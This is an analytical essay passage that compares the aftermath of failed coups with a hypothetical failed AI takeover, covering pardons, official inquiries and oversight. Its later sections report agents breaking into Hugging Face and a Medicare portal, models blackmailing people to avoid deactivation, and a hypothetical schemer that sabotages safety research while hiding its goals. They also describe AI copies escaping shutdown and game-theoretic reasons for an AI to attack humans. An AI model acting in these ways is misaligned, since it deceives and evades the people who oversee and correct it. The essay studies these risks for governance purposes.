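KBIA's *Both sides now?* (2026) reports that lawyers for Representative Jamie Raskin asked the court to appoint an outside lawyer to defend the charges. Judges had done so when the Justice Department tried to drop charges against Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, and Eric Adams, then mayor of New York. This time they reluctantly dismissed the charges without appointing one. *DOJ drops charges against Jan. 6 rioter Dominic Pezzola* (Rowe, 2026) reports that in July the department dropped its case against Pezzola, whom prosecutors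 had accused of opening the first breach in the Capitol. By November the department was trying to erase the conviction of Trump's ally Steve Bannon for defying the Select Committee's subpoena.

Within two weeks of the inauguration, the Justice Department also fired more than a dozen prosecutors who had worked for Smith, and others who had handled the riot cases. A department task force has been examining the investigators' work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The firings and the review may discourage officials from pursuing a powerful suspect in future, since they have seen that such a suspect could win an election and become their employer.

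Some defendants now want compensation. The administration agreed to pay nearly $5 million to the family of Ashli Babbitt, whom a police officer shot dead during the riot. The Justice Department also planned a $1.8 billion fund for people who claimed that the government had persecuted them. ABC News reported in *'They should be reimbursed'* (2026) that the department had dropped the plan by June 2026, after leading Senate Republicans objected.

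By October at least 199 people had sued the government, 53 of whom had been convicted of assaulting, resisting or impeding officers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump-pardoned January 6 US Capitol rioters file lawsuits seeking taxpayer-funded payouts*. Many say that officials coerced guilty pleas or mistreated them in custody. One of their lawyers expects to represent more than 400 people. Any payments would come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent fund that the government can use without a new vote in Congress.

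The Justice Department could settle these lawsuits, much as it agreed to erase the convictions, but it has resisted some so far. In earlier cases, including one by five Proud Boys, it argued that people generally cannot sue over prosecutors' charging decisions, that the claims missed a two-year deadline, and that a grand jury's indictment is presumed to rest on probable cause.

Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats in the November 2026 elections, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). In *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, St. George (2026) expects the new Congress, which sits from January, to investigate the administration. Congress can question officials about settlements and bargain over spending, but it cannot reverse a pardon. Stopping the payments by law would probably require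 overriding a veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

### What it took to undo each measure

| Measure | What it took to undo or weaken it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and most convictions | The president's decision | Pardoned or commuted |
| Convictions that survived the commutations | A Justice Department request and judges' consent | Largely erased |
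| Federal indictment of Trump | An election victory and a department policy | Dismissed |
| Obstruction charges | A Supreme Court majority | Narrowed |
| Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 | Repeal by Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds override | In force |

The measures that depended on one person or one department did not survive a change of president. This was partly because they were easy to remove, but someone also had to want them gone. Trump had promised to pardon the rioters, and he may have had less reason to push for repealing a law about counting electoral votes.

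The Constitution's ban on insurrectionists was harder to lift than any of the measures in the table, yet it never kept Trump off the ballot. A measure can therefore fail without being repealed if no one has the authority or the will to enforce it. The Supreme Court's limits on that ban and on prosecuting presidents may last much longer than the convictions did. Only a later ruling or a constitutional amendment can remove the immunity the Court recognized.

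A presidential pardon can't end a state prosecution or a private lawsuit, but either can fail for other reasons. In 2023, Georgia charged Trump over the 2020 election. A court later disqualified the local prosecutor, and her replacement dropped the case in November 2025. Roll Call reported in January 2025 that Democratic lawmakers and the families of police officers were still suing Trump. The evidence has lasted better than the verdicts, because the videos and court filings remain public. Anyone can compare them with the White House's *January 6* (2026), which calls the event a peaceful protest.

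### Whether punishment or pardon affects later violence

In the model by Gassebner and colleagues, plotters are more willing to act when failure would harm them less. A pardon reduces that harm, so supporters of a leader who might return to office and pardon them could see less risk in breaking the law for him. They would also have more reason to make sure he wins.

Some evidence suggests that prosecutions deter future abuses. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (Kim and Sikkink, 2010) covers 100 countries and finds that trials for human rights abuses were followed by less repression. But it measures abuses such as torture by state agents, not attacks by a losing candidate's supporters. Repression may also have already been falling in countries able to hold such trials.

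Leniency was followed by another revolt in some cases but not in others. Tejero's light punishment for the 1978 plot did not stop him from storming Spain's parliament in 1981. Some of the Argentine rebels whom Menem pardoned in 1989 rebelled again the next year. But Spain pardoned Armada in 1988 without further trouble, perhaps because it had changed the army first.

Evidence on the American pardons is weak. According to Kochi (2026), a report by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) found that at least 33 pardoned rioters, about 2 per cent of those who received clemency, had been arrested for or convicted of other offences. The count comes from Trump's political opponents, and some of the offences may have come before the pardons. It also lacks a comparison group of similar people who were not pardoned, and one would be hard to find because the clemency covered nearly everyone on the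 same day.

Good Morning America's *A year later, some Jan. 6 rioters are emboldened by Trump's pardons* (2026) describes rioters who returned to the Capitol for the fifth anniversary, but attending a rally is not violence. Chin and Wright give their opinion in ArcaMax that future self-coup plotters may feel emboldened if nobody holds earlier ones to account. This is plausible, but nobody can yet say how much the 2025 clemency changed the risk.

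### Promises, an accord and statutes on AI

Rules made after a failed AI takeover would face the same difficulty, because fear would fade while the reasons to relax the rules remained. Companies can withdraw some current AI commitments as easily as a president can commute a sentence. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its commitment to pause training because the commitment was part of its own policy. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. The Accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Illinois SB 315 instead puts developers' duties in state law, which a company cannot change by revising its policy.

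An invented example shows why it matters who has to agree before a commitment ends. Suppose each person or institution involved has a 30 per cent chance each year of wanting to end it, independently of the others and of earlier years.

| Commitment | Chance that it ends in a year | Chance that it lasts four years |
|---|---|---|
| A company's promise, which it can withdraw alone | 30% | 24% |
| An accord that either the company or the White House can end | 51% | 6% |
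| A statute that two legislative chambers and a governor must agree to repeal | 2.7% | 90% |

Adding signatories makes a commitment stronger if all of them must agree to end it. If any one of them can end it alone, each addition makes it weaker. The statute's advantage shrinks if one party controls both chambers and the governor's office, because all three may then want repeal at the same time.

The law's advantage over the company's promise also shrinks if only one official enforces the law. The laws against seditious conspiracy remained in force while the Justice Department was erasing convictions under them. If a sole enforcer has a 30 per cent chance each year of giving up enforcement for good, the law has only a 24 per cent chance of working for four years, the same as the company's promise. With two independent enforcers who each have that 30 per cent risk and can act alone, the chance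 that at least one is still enforcing the law after four years rises to about 42 per cent, leaving repeal aside.

A company's promise would last longer if someone else had to approve withdrawing it. The company could give that power to independent trustees, or write the promise into contracts with customers, who could then claim damages for a breach. Requiring public notice before a withdrawal would give regulators time to respond. A company would still be most likely to want to abandon a pause when its rivals were catching up, but an agreement that applied equally to those rivals would reduce the pressure.

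The White House Accord would need support from outside the White House to survive a president who lost interest. The government could require the audits in its purchasing contracts, so a company that stopped them would lose government business. Auditors could publish their findings and report to a body whose head serves a fixed term. Congress could also turn the promises into law, ideally while the companies that signed them would still be embarrassed to object.

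A state law such as SB 315 has the advantage that the president cannot pardon violations of it, but Congress could override it with a weaker federal law. To keep such a law working, a legislature could:

- let both the attorney general and people whom a violation harms go to court;
- guarantee the enforcement agency's budget for several years;
- allow enough time to bring a case, because investigators may take years to understand what an AI system did;
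- require judges to appoint someone to defend a penalty if the state and the company both ask to cancel it.

Rules written in alarm can also be wrong, and making them hard to repeal keeps their mistakes in place. Even so, a duty to undergo audits should not expire on a fixed date the way emergency powers should, because the companies it applies to would benefit if it lapsed. A legislature could review the duty every few years but leave it in force until it votes to change it.

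## Holding an official inquiry and carrying out its reforms

Courts decide whether particular people broke the law, but they rarely explain why nobody noticed a plot or what an army should change to stop its officers from trying again. A government can give those questions to an official inquiry, which collects evidence, publishes an account and recommends reforms. The coup inquiries compared here gathered plenty of evidence, but it is hard to find a lasting reform that any of them clearly caused.

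### Choices in setting up an inquiry

Whoever appoints an inquiry's members can choose people who will not embarrass them. In Trinidad and Tobago, for example, the president appoints commissioners on the cabinet's advice, according to a legal instrument from its government. A parliament can appoint its own inquiry, but the majority party will usually control it.

An inquiry needs the power to summon witnesses and demand documents, because otherwise it will hear only from people who want to talk. It also needs rules on how prosecutors can use testimony. Witnesses say less if their answers can be used against them, but full immunity lets guilty witnesses escape punishment. One compromise stops prosecutors from using a witness's own statements against that witness but lets them build a case from other evidence.

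A short deadline for the inquiry favours officials who are slow to hand over documents, but a long one means the ministers who asked for the report may have left office before it arrives.

Someone also has to answer the inquiry's recommendations. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, cannot order changes. But when it sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, and so cannot simply ignore it.

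### The Philippines: two commissions in fourteen years

The Philippine government formed the Davide Commission in 1990, after the most serious of several coup attempts against President Corazon Aquino. In July 2003 soldiers calling themselves the Magdalo group occupied the Oakwood building in Manila's business district for about 20 hours. A new commission led by Florentino Feliciano, a retired Supreme Court justice, investigated them.

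The Feliciano Commission held its hearings and wrote its report in two and a half months. The Philippine Star's *Release of coup report timed with Bush visit?* (2003) quotes one of its members, a former mutineer named Robles, as saying that whole days of testimony took up 80 per cent of that time and that the Davide Commission had more time. The mutineers' lawyer claimed that the government had timed the report's release for President George W. Bush's visit. The Inquirer's *Oakwood mutiny* reports that the commission concluded the mutiny was a "well-planned" attempt to take power, although many people had seen it as a spontaneous protest against corruption.

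A second mutiny suggests that the Davide Commission had not solved the problem, but it doesn't show whether the government ignored the commission's advice or followed advice that didn't work.

President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo ordered the armed forces to carry out reforms, but The Philippine Star's *GMA orders AFP reforms carried out* (2004) describes a group still making the Magdalo group's complaints about pay, housing and careers. Senator Gregorio Honasan, who had led coup attempts against Aquino, urged the government to pursue the commission's recommendations sincerely. In November 2007 Antonio Trillanes, the Magdalo group's spokesman, walked out of his trial and took over another Manila hotel.

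The armed forces changed after 2003, but the Inquirer also quotes a claim that some of the changes had begun before the mutiny and that the mutiny only sped them up. If so, the commission deserves only part of the credit.

### Trinidad and Tobago: a commission twenty years late

On 27 July 1990 armed members of the Jamaat al Muslimeen, a radical Muslim group, blew up the police headquarters in Port of Spain and invaded parliament. Trinidadians call this an attempted coup, though Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup would exclude it because the attackers came from outside the state. The episode ended with an amnesty for the rebels.

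According to the Parliament of Trinidad and Tobago's *Report of the Commission of Enquiry into the 1990 Attempted Coup*, no official public inquiry examined the coup attempt for twenty years. A commission under the Barbadian lawyer Sir David Simmons was appointed in September 2010 and took three years to finish its hearings. The commission noted that its terms then allowed it four months to report, but the president did not receive the report until March 2014.

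The commission's recommendations included state compensation for people whom the rebels had beaten or detained (Amsterdam News, 2014), a National Operations Centre and a national day of remembrance. The government that had appointed the commission set up the centre, but the next government merged it into another agency, according to Counterpunch TT. Global Voices' *It's been 30 years since the attempted coup in Trinidad and Tobago* (2020) reports that Trinidad and Tobago's president said that year she was disappointed that there was still no official commemoration. On the 35th anniversary in 2025, former officials were still asking for action, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Survivors call for action on 1990 coup report 35 years later*.

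The recommendations seem to have lost their urgency because of the delay. A day of remembrance is cheap, so expense does not explain why it took so long.

### Turkey: a report without legal force

Turkey's parliament acted much faster, setting up a commission with members from all four parties on 26 July 2016, eleven days after the coup attempt. But the commission did not start work until October, and its mandate lasted three months. It abruptly ended its work in December, before the mandate expired, at President Erdoğan's behest, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey coup commission ends work, questions linger* (2016).

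Turkey's coup commission had heard 141 people in person and received written answers from another 61, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey’s coup commission wraps up work with little outcome*. The 141 did not include Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, or Hakan Fidan, the head of intelligence. Their meetings before the coup attempt remain unexplained. The German broadcaster DW says it is also unclear why the army had stopped dismissing officers with links to the Gülen movement between 2010 and 2015.

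The chairman of the Turkish parliament's commission on the 2016 coup attempt, a member of the ruling party, submitted a 637-page report in July 2017. Two days later, opposition members objected that the text had large additions and was not the one they had seen. The dispute was still unresolved when a new parliamentary term began in June 2018 and unfinished inquiries lapsed under parliament's rules. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s parliament says 2016 coup inquiry produced no legally valid final report* adds that the hearing transcripts remain public. But the speaker's office once denied receiving the report, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkish parliament speaker’s office denies receiving 2016 coup attempt inquiry report*.

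Selçuk Özdağ, the commission's former vice-chairman, gave another explanation. He said the authorities withheld the report because lawyers warned that it could help Gülen's followers claim compensation, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Parliament report on 2016 coup bid unpublished over fears of compensation claims*. Özdağ had left Erdoğan's party by then, so he had a motive to embarrass it. Either way, the commission could not finish its report without the cooperation of a majority that had little to gain from it.

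### The January 6 Select Committee

Almost six months after the attack on the Capitol, the US House of Representatives set up a Select Committee with the power to subpoena witnesses. The Republican leader withdrew his nominees after the Speaker rejected two of them, so the only Republicans on the committee were two critics of Trump. This helped the committee work quickly and agree on its findings, but it also made the findings easier for Trump's supporters to dismiss.

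Congress clearly enacted one of the eleven items in the January 6 Select Committee's *Recommendations*, the Electoral Count Reform Act. The act makes the vice-president's role in counting electoral votes purely ceremonial. It also raises the support an objection needs to one-fifth of each chamber, ensures that each state sends one conclusive slate of electors, and speeds up court review, according to Democracy Docket's *Electoral Count Reform Act Heads to President Biden for His Signature*.

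Even this reform was under way before the committee recommended it. Senators from both parties had begun discussing the issue in January 2022, according to the League of Women Voters' *Reforming the Electoral Count Act*, and the Senate passed the bill on 22 December, the day the committee released its final report. The recommendation therefore came too late to affect the outcome, though the committee's hearings that summer may have helped, and two of its members had written the House's version.

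The other recommendations fared worse:

- The committee asked for the counting of electoral votes to receive the security of an inauguration. The Department of Homeland Security arranged this for January 2025.
- It wanted Congress to amend the obstruction law if courts read it narrowly. The Supreme Court did so in 2024, but Congress did not act.
- It wanted a law letting the House enforce its subpoenas in federal court, and a formal way to decide whom the Fourteenth Amendment bars from office. Congress passed neither.
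- It wanted prosecutors to hold those responsible to account. Many of the resulting convictions did not survive Trump's return.

Most of the rest ask officials to "consider", "continue" or "evaluate" something, so nobody could say with confidence whether they had complied.

| Inquiry | Appointed by | Delay before it began | Main recommendations | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davide | Philippine government | Weeks | Measures to prevent further coups | Another mutiny followed in 2003 |
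| Feliciano | Philippine government | Weeks | Military reforms | Arroyo ordered reforms; complaints continued |
| Trinidad and Tobago | President, on the cabinet's advice | 20 years | Compensation, a day of remembrance, an operations centre | Centre created, then absorbed by another agency |
| Turkey | Parliament | 11 weeks | None with legal force | Inquiry lapsed in 2018 |
| January 6 | House of Representatives | 6 months | Electoral count reform and ten others | Electoral count reform enacted; most others not |

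### Why recommendations lapse

For a recommendation to last, the inquiry has to publish it, the government has to accept it, officials have to carry it out, and the next government has to keep it. Even if each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 41 per cent. Turkey's commission failed at publication, and in Trinidad the next government did not keep the operations centre.

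Inquiries usually disband when they report, so they cannot check whether their recommendations are carried out. The Institute for Government, a British research organization, found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries held in Britain since 1990.

Governments can be too generous when they assess their own progress on reforms. Canada's government cut short an inquiry into the conduct of its soldiers in Somalia after 27 months and $25 million. Members of the governing party then claimed that the government had implemented up to three-quarters of the recommendations, "or will", according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Somalia Inquiry's Damning Report*. That figure is almost useless as a measure of progress because it combines completed reforms with promised ones.

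A government may also be right to reject a recommendation, because commissioners don't have to fund their proposals or deal with the side effects. It is therefore better to require the government to respond with reasons by a fixed date than to require it to accept every recommendation.

### How investigators examined the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI investigated itself with help from outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of the terms of its investigation.

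Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but extended the work after the investigators pointed out gaps in their data. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They interviewed nine researchers. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

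OpenAI set the period that the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. That period excluded the unauthorized message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. None of the questions covered how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

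The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report noted otherwise.

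The investigators also had too much data to read themselves. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although Sol accounted for the other 5 per cent or so of the agents under investigation. METR found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied.

METR also admitted that it had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. It said this had affected judgment calls in drafting, but it stood by its conclusions. An inquiry with legal powers would not depend on the company's goodwill in this way.

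OpenAI tightened its training requirements and later introduced Control Room, its central stop system. These changes came from the company's own review, which drew partly on the outside findings. The terms of the investigation did not let METR and Redwood judge the changes. The investigation established well what the agents had done, but it gave the public little basis for deciding whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

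### Official scrutiny in Australia and the United States

Australia held two inquiries that covered an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access in June 2026 to a statistics portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The prime minister's department ran a rapid review with several other bodies, including Services Australia, the agency whose portal the agent had entered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the findings.

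The Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from the AI review, but some commit it only to considering changes. One asks the government to "consider" making companies report AI incidents within a set time. Another asks officials to explore a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The published review creates no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Ministers have gone further by promising a regulator that can impose penalties, and they plan to introduce legislation in 2027.

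A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties questioned OpenAI in public. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also revealed delays in Canberra. Government departments conducting their own review had less reason to publicize those delays.

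The committee also faced political suspicion. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's early advice. The committee's final report in November made 46 recommendations, including a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which could check whether the others were carried out.

In the United States, OpenAI faces a Senate investigation and a lawsuit by California. A Senate committee can demand documents, but nobody has to act on what it finds. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence, but the two sides may settle before the public sees it, and the court's task is to decide whether the company is liable.

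### A standing investigator and embedded evaluators

METR wants developers to track incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has already documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, escaped tests or faked results.

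A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* went further, asking for investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has, and for the law to require this if companies refuse. A permanent body of this kind could train staff and agree on secure access before a crisis, then check a year afterwards what had changed. It should probably be separate from any regulator that imposes fines, because engineers would speak more freely to it. Australia's planned regulator would both evaluate models and punish companies, which would make engineers less likely to be candid.

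To reduce this problem, the Australian committee recommended barring regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies had been required to report, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently. The committee also proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". In September 2026 Anthropic voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

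| Form of scrutiny | Who appoints | Access to evidence | Duration | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI invited them | What OpenAI agreed to provide | Six days on site | Nobody |
| Australia's rapid review | The government | Mainly government records | About two months | The government, which chose the reviewers |
| Australian committee | Parliament | Public hearings and submissions | About three months | The government, by convention |
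| Companies' embedded evaluators | The company, unless a law says otherwise | Potentially the widest | Continuous | Nobody yet |

Embedded evaluators could notice a problem before it became an incident and would already know where the records were. But people who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook, and METR felt some pressure after only six days to preserve a good relationship. A public body could choose and pay the evaluators, rotate them between companies, and guarantee their right to publish safety findings without company approval.

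After a failed AI takeover, a full inquiry could easily take a year, but developers would want to restart their systems much sooner. METR's report appeared on 26 August 2026, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days later. An inquiry should therefore be able to issue urgent recommendations before it finishes, and the developer should have to answer them before restarting its systems.

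## Where the comparison with coups fails

An AI system differs from a military officer in ways that weaken some of the lessons drawn from coups. Other writers have compared AI takeovers with coups, but mainly to describe how a takeover might begin. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean army's successful coup against President Salvador Allende in 1973 as a precedent for a sudden takeover. Allende could do little to stop the army, even though his party had increased its share of the vote six months earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, whereas a few people with highly advanced AI might manage alone, and it lists the AI system itself as a possible perpetrator. A commenter in the forum discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* calls AI takeovers "AI coups".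 None of these comparisons covers the aftermath of a failed attempt.

### What staying out of an attempt reveals

A failed coup forces some officers to choose sides in public, so the government learns who sent tanks and who refused to. An AI system that did not join a takeover attempt may have stayed out only because it expected the attempt to fail. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned model called CoCo-Q that would like to seize power but knows it is too weak. It mostly does its assigned work, sometimes sabotages safety research where the results are hard to check, and never attempts a takeover. The developer learns nothing about CoCo-Q's goals and deploys a stronger model, which does take over. The story is fictional, but CoCo-Q never has to make a mistake that would expose it.

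Suppose an officer has a 20 per cent chance of being disloyal, and a disloyal officer would join a coup 60 per cent of the time. If he stays out of a coup, the chance that he is disloyal falls to about 9 per cent. Suppose an AI system is just as likely to be hostile, but a hostile system would join a weak takeover attempt only 10 per cent of the time. If it stays out, the chance that it is hostile falls only to about 18 per cent.

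Officers also hide their loyalties, so the contrast with AI systems is limited. During Spain's 1981 coup attempt, most commanders waited to hear from the king, and the government could not tell which of them would have followed the plotters. But an officer usually has to decide within hours whether to join a coup, while an AI system could let several takeover attempts go by before acting. Hidden opponents remain after a failed coup, and this lesson applies even more strongly to AI systems. A system's good behaviour during another system's attempt is therefore a poor reason to relax controls on it.

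### Whether punishment can deter an AI system

In the model by Gassebner and colleagues, plotters act when *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C* exceeds the value to them of leaving things as they are, which we can call *S*. Here *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the value of succeeding and *C* is the value of failing. Prison or execution makes *C* very low for an officer, while his salary and pension keep *S* high. A misaligned AI system that expects its developers to retrain or replace it may have nothing comparable to lose. If failing would leave it no worse off than waiting, *C* equals *S*, and the condition becomes *p*(*B* − *S*) > 0. Any chance of success, however small, would then make an attempt worthwhile if the system preferred success to waiting.

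*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It treats humans and capable, misaligned AI systems as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

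In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side gains more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Legal penalties would barely deter the AI, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein chose these payoffs, and they acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic analyses of AI risk assume a system could take over very easily. Without that assumption, the system faces a much more complicated choice, as an officer considering a coup does.

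Current models respond to the chance of being audited. In earlier experiments, models facing deactivation had blackmailed the people responsible. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested three models, varying the stated probability of an audit from 0 to 95 per cent. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as that probability rose. Warning the models that engineers would lose their jobs, or that other instances of the agent would be deactivated, made no consistent difference. Those warnings concerned harm to others, so the experiment does not show whether a model would respond to the threat of being punished itself.

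If avoiding deactivation had been the models' only goal, the audits should have mattered little, since the models faced deactivation anyway. Perhaps their training had made them somewhat reluctant to misbehave when people are watching. That is mildly reassuring about these models, but a more strategic system might not have the same reluctance.

Threats can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In one of the blackmail tests, GPT-4.5 responded to an imminent wipe by planning to exploit an employee's personal situation, according to reasoning quoted in a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that heavier penalties deter misbehaviour but reduce the pressure to audit, presumably because an auditor who rarely finds anything has less reason to look.

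However, some soldiers obey out of principle as well as fear. The Russian officers Taylor studied, for example, believed that they should not choose their country's rulers. O'Keefe et al. (2025) similarly propose that developers design AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings to comply rigorously with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order even if nobody could punish it for obeying. But this protects people only as far as the training works, and a takeover attempt would show that some training had failed.

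Harsh punishment after a failed coup is therefore a poor model for dealing with AI systems, though it may still deter people who might help an AI system take over. Measures that make a takeover less likely to succeed, such as frequent audits and restricted access, can work whether or not the system fears punishment.

### Bargaining with AI systems

If people cannot make failure any worse for an AI system, they can still make restraint more attractive. With *B* at 100 and *C* at 0, a system would gamble on any chance of success if *S* were 0. With *S* at 10, it would gamble only on a chance above 10 per cent.

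A right not to be deleted would be an unreliable way to raise *S*. In one version of Salib and Goldstein's model, humans exploit an AI system's work but respect this right. The system gets 1,500 if it obeys, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if the gain from a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement fails. The system would still need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would then get less than the 3,000 from leaving it alone. Also, humans would always be tempted to withdraw the right, because they give something up by respecting it, and the system would know this.

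Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Trade would benefit both humans and AI systems, giving each side a continuing reason not to destroy the other. Peace would still not be certain, because if either side expected an attack, its best option would be to attack too. A system strong enough to win with almost no losses would also have no incentive to trade, and a system might use its earnings to become that strong. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a duty not to improve a system's own capabilities without human oversight.

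Redwood Research's proposal is narrower and easier to apply after a failed attempt. A developer would donate to a foundation that represents a model's interests. In return, the model would reveal its misalignment, report security flaws or disclose the signals that other copies use to collude. The offer is most likely to appeal to a model like CoCo-Q, which has little chance of winning and expects a successor to replace it.

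Such a model would have good reason to doubt the offer. Developers often place models in invented situations without telling them, and Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that AI systems are poorly placed to judge what humans tell them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that the parties can complete and verify soon, so that less depends on long-term promises.

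There is little evidence on whether paying AIs works. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which researchers let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. It took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection to Anthropic's head of model welfare. It is also unclear whether a deal with one running copy of a model would bind the others.

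Soldiers in Argentina rebelled again after their first mutiny won concessions, which shows the danger of making concessions just after a revolt. A government that offered terms to an AI system that had just attacked it might teach other systems that attacks produce offers. It could reduce this risk by setting its terms before any attack, or by offering them only to systems that had not taken part. Even then, as Transformer points out, paying for evidence of past scheming could encourage a model to scheme and keep the evidence to sell.

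### Copies that need no conspiracy

Officers planning a coup have to find out who agrees with them without alerting anyone who does not. Governments exploit this difficulty by dividing commands and using informers. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even millions of copies of an AI system are best described as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Such a system would have no one to recruit. It would also have no waverers for a president to win over with a broadcast, as the Spanish king did in 1981.

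Copies could still have conflicting goals. Copies that want as much computing power as possible for the same problem can cooperate easily, but a copy that wants to keep itself running may compete with others for the same machines. The agents that broke into Hugging Face messaged one another constantly. Even closely related agents may therefore need to communicate to carry out a complicated operation, so it is still worth monitoring their channels. Separate controls for power grids, networks and weapons are also still worthwhile, because even a perfectly united attacker would have to break into each of them.

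### Growth between attempts

An army usually takes years to grow much stronger, so a government that has just defeated a coup has some idea how strong the next attempt could be. AI capabilities can change far more between two attempts. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. It estimated this length at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. That is more than a fourfold increase in about seven months. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it could not say how far above 16 hours the newer model's limit was.

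A longer time horizon is not a measure of the ability to seize power, but a developer that has defeated one model cannot assume that its defences would stop the next. An inquiry that takes two years may also describe systems that are no longer in use. The pace of change could also cause conflict. Salib and Goldstein note that a side that expects its opponent to become stronger has a reason to strike early, so people might attack AI systems that are not yet a threat, and the systems might anticipate the attack.

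The best reply is that defenders can use newer models too. An attacker running on last year's weights would be monitored by this year's systems, whereas a deposed general may be as capable as his successor. This helps only if the newer systems are trustworthy, which is the guardianship dilemma again. Defeating one takeover attempt is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a developer than defeating a military coup is for a government. This strengthens the case for restarting systems in stages, with new tests at each stage.

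### Weights that outlast a defeat

A government that jails a coup plotter knows where he is, but an AI system that attempted a takeover could have copies elsewhere. A model's weights are a file, and Salib and Goldstein observe that replicating an AI system is as easy as copying and pasting. Suppose a system left 20 copies on machines around the world, and searchers have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they miss at least one is 64 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, it is still 18 per cent.

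A surviving copy of the AI does nothing until someone or something runs it, which takes suitable machines, electricity and either money or a human helper. It does not improve in storage, though the defences against it may improve in the meantime. Human plotters also return, as Tejero did in Spain.

Because copies of the AI may survive a shutdown, a plan can't rely on the shutdown to end the danger the way a government might rely on a verdict after a failed coup. This possibility strengthens the case for fixed end dates on emergency powers. It is also a reason to continue some monitoring of large computing centres long after the emergency has ended.

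### The missing base rate

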